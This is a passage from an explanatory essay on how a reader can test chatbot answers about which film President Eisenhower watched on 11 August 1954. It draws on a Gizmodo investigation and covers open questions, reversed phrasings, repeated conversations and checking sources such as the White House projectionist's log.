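A careful reader could start with an open question in a new conversation, such as "What film, if any, did Eisenhower watch on 11 August 1954?" This does not mention *Suddenly*, so the model has no suggestion to agree with, and a lucky guess is far less likely than with a yes-or-no question. The words "if any" allow for the possibility that he watched nothing. Gizmodo's writer had asked which film Eisenhower watched, and Copilot seemed to assume there had been one. A different film in reply would cast doubt on the original claim, but the same film would add little support because it may just be the model's most likely guess. It is also better to leave out "I believe it was *Suddenly*", since models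 may not handle a user's mistaken beliefs reliably, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025).

The question "Did Eisenhower watch *Suddenly* that day?" is harder to reverse, because it has no natural opposite that avoids the word "not". A question about the film's release date is easier. The reader can ask "Did *Suddenly* come out before 11 August 1954?" in one conversation and "Did *Suddenly* come out after 11 August 1954?" in another. Two yeses would show that the model's answers about the date are unreliable. A no followed by a yes would be consistent and, in this case, correct, since the film came out on 7 October 1954. The later release makes it less plausible that Eisenhower watched the film that day but does not rule it out, because presidents sometimes saw films before their release. The reader would still need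 to look up the date.

Repeating the open question in several fresh conversations can expose a guess. Five different films in five tries would be a clear warning, and Copilot's two modes did name different films. Agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. *Suddenly* was the only film that appeared in two of the chatbots' answers, so a reader who went with the most common answer would have chosen it. Gizmodo's writer suspected that the same background fact had misled both systems. According to Wikipedia, the film's screenwriter got the idea from reading about Eisenhower's trips to Palm Springs.

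The reader can also add "If you don't know, say so." An abstention would suggest that the fact is hard to find and give the reader more reason to doubt confident answers from other systems, but it would not show that there was no screening. "There is no evidence" is a claim about the record, not an abstention, and it can be false. Perplexity replied that no credible evidence showed Wilson watching a film on 6 March 1917, although a published book names a film for that date. A model that is allowed to abstain may also withhold an answer it would have got right, or it may still guess.

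All of these steps test the model. To test the claim itself, the reader has to find a source and check it for the president, the film and the date. Copilot's long report would fail this test because it states that no log entry was found for the screening and relies instead on the film's theme and release date. Gizmodo's writer had a copy of the log kept by the White House projectionist, Paul Fischer, which lists *River of No Return* for 11 August 1954.

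Even then, the reader should check whether apparently separate sources are independent. Grok found the right answer in a 2019 social media post by the same writer, which cited no source. After Gizmodo published its article, ChatGPT began to answer correctly and cited the article. All four appear to agree only because they depend on one writer's research, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond the log.

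Original records can contain mistakes too. The White House diary for 1 June 1985 places Reagan at the White House, but his published diaries and the staff's schedule show that he was at Camp David, where he watched *Topaz* that day. Fischer's log is strong evidence about Eisenhower because Fischer ran the projector, but a schedule that placed Eisenhower in another city that evening would be a good reason to doubt the entry.
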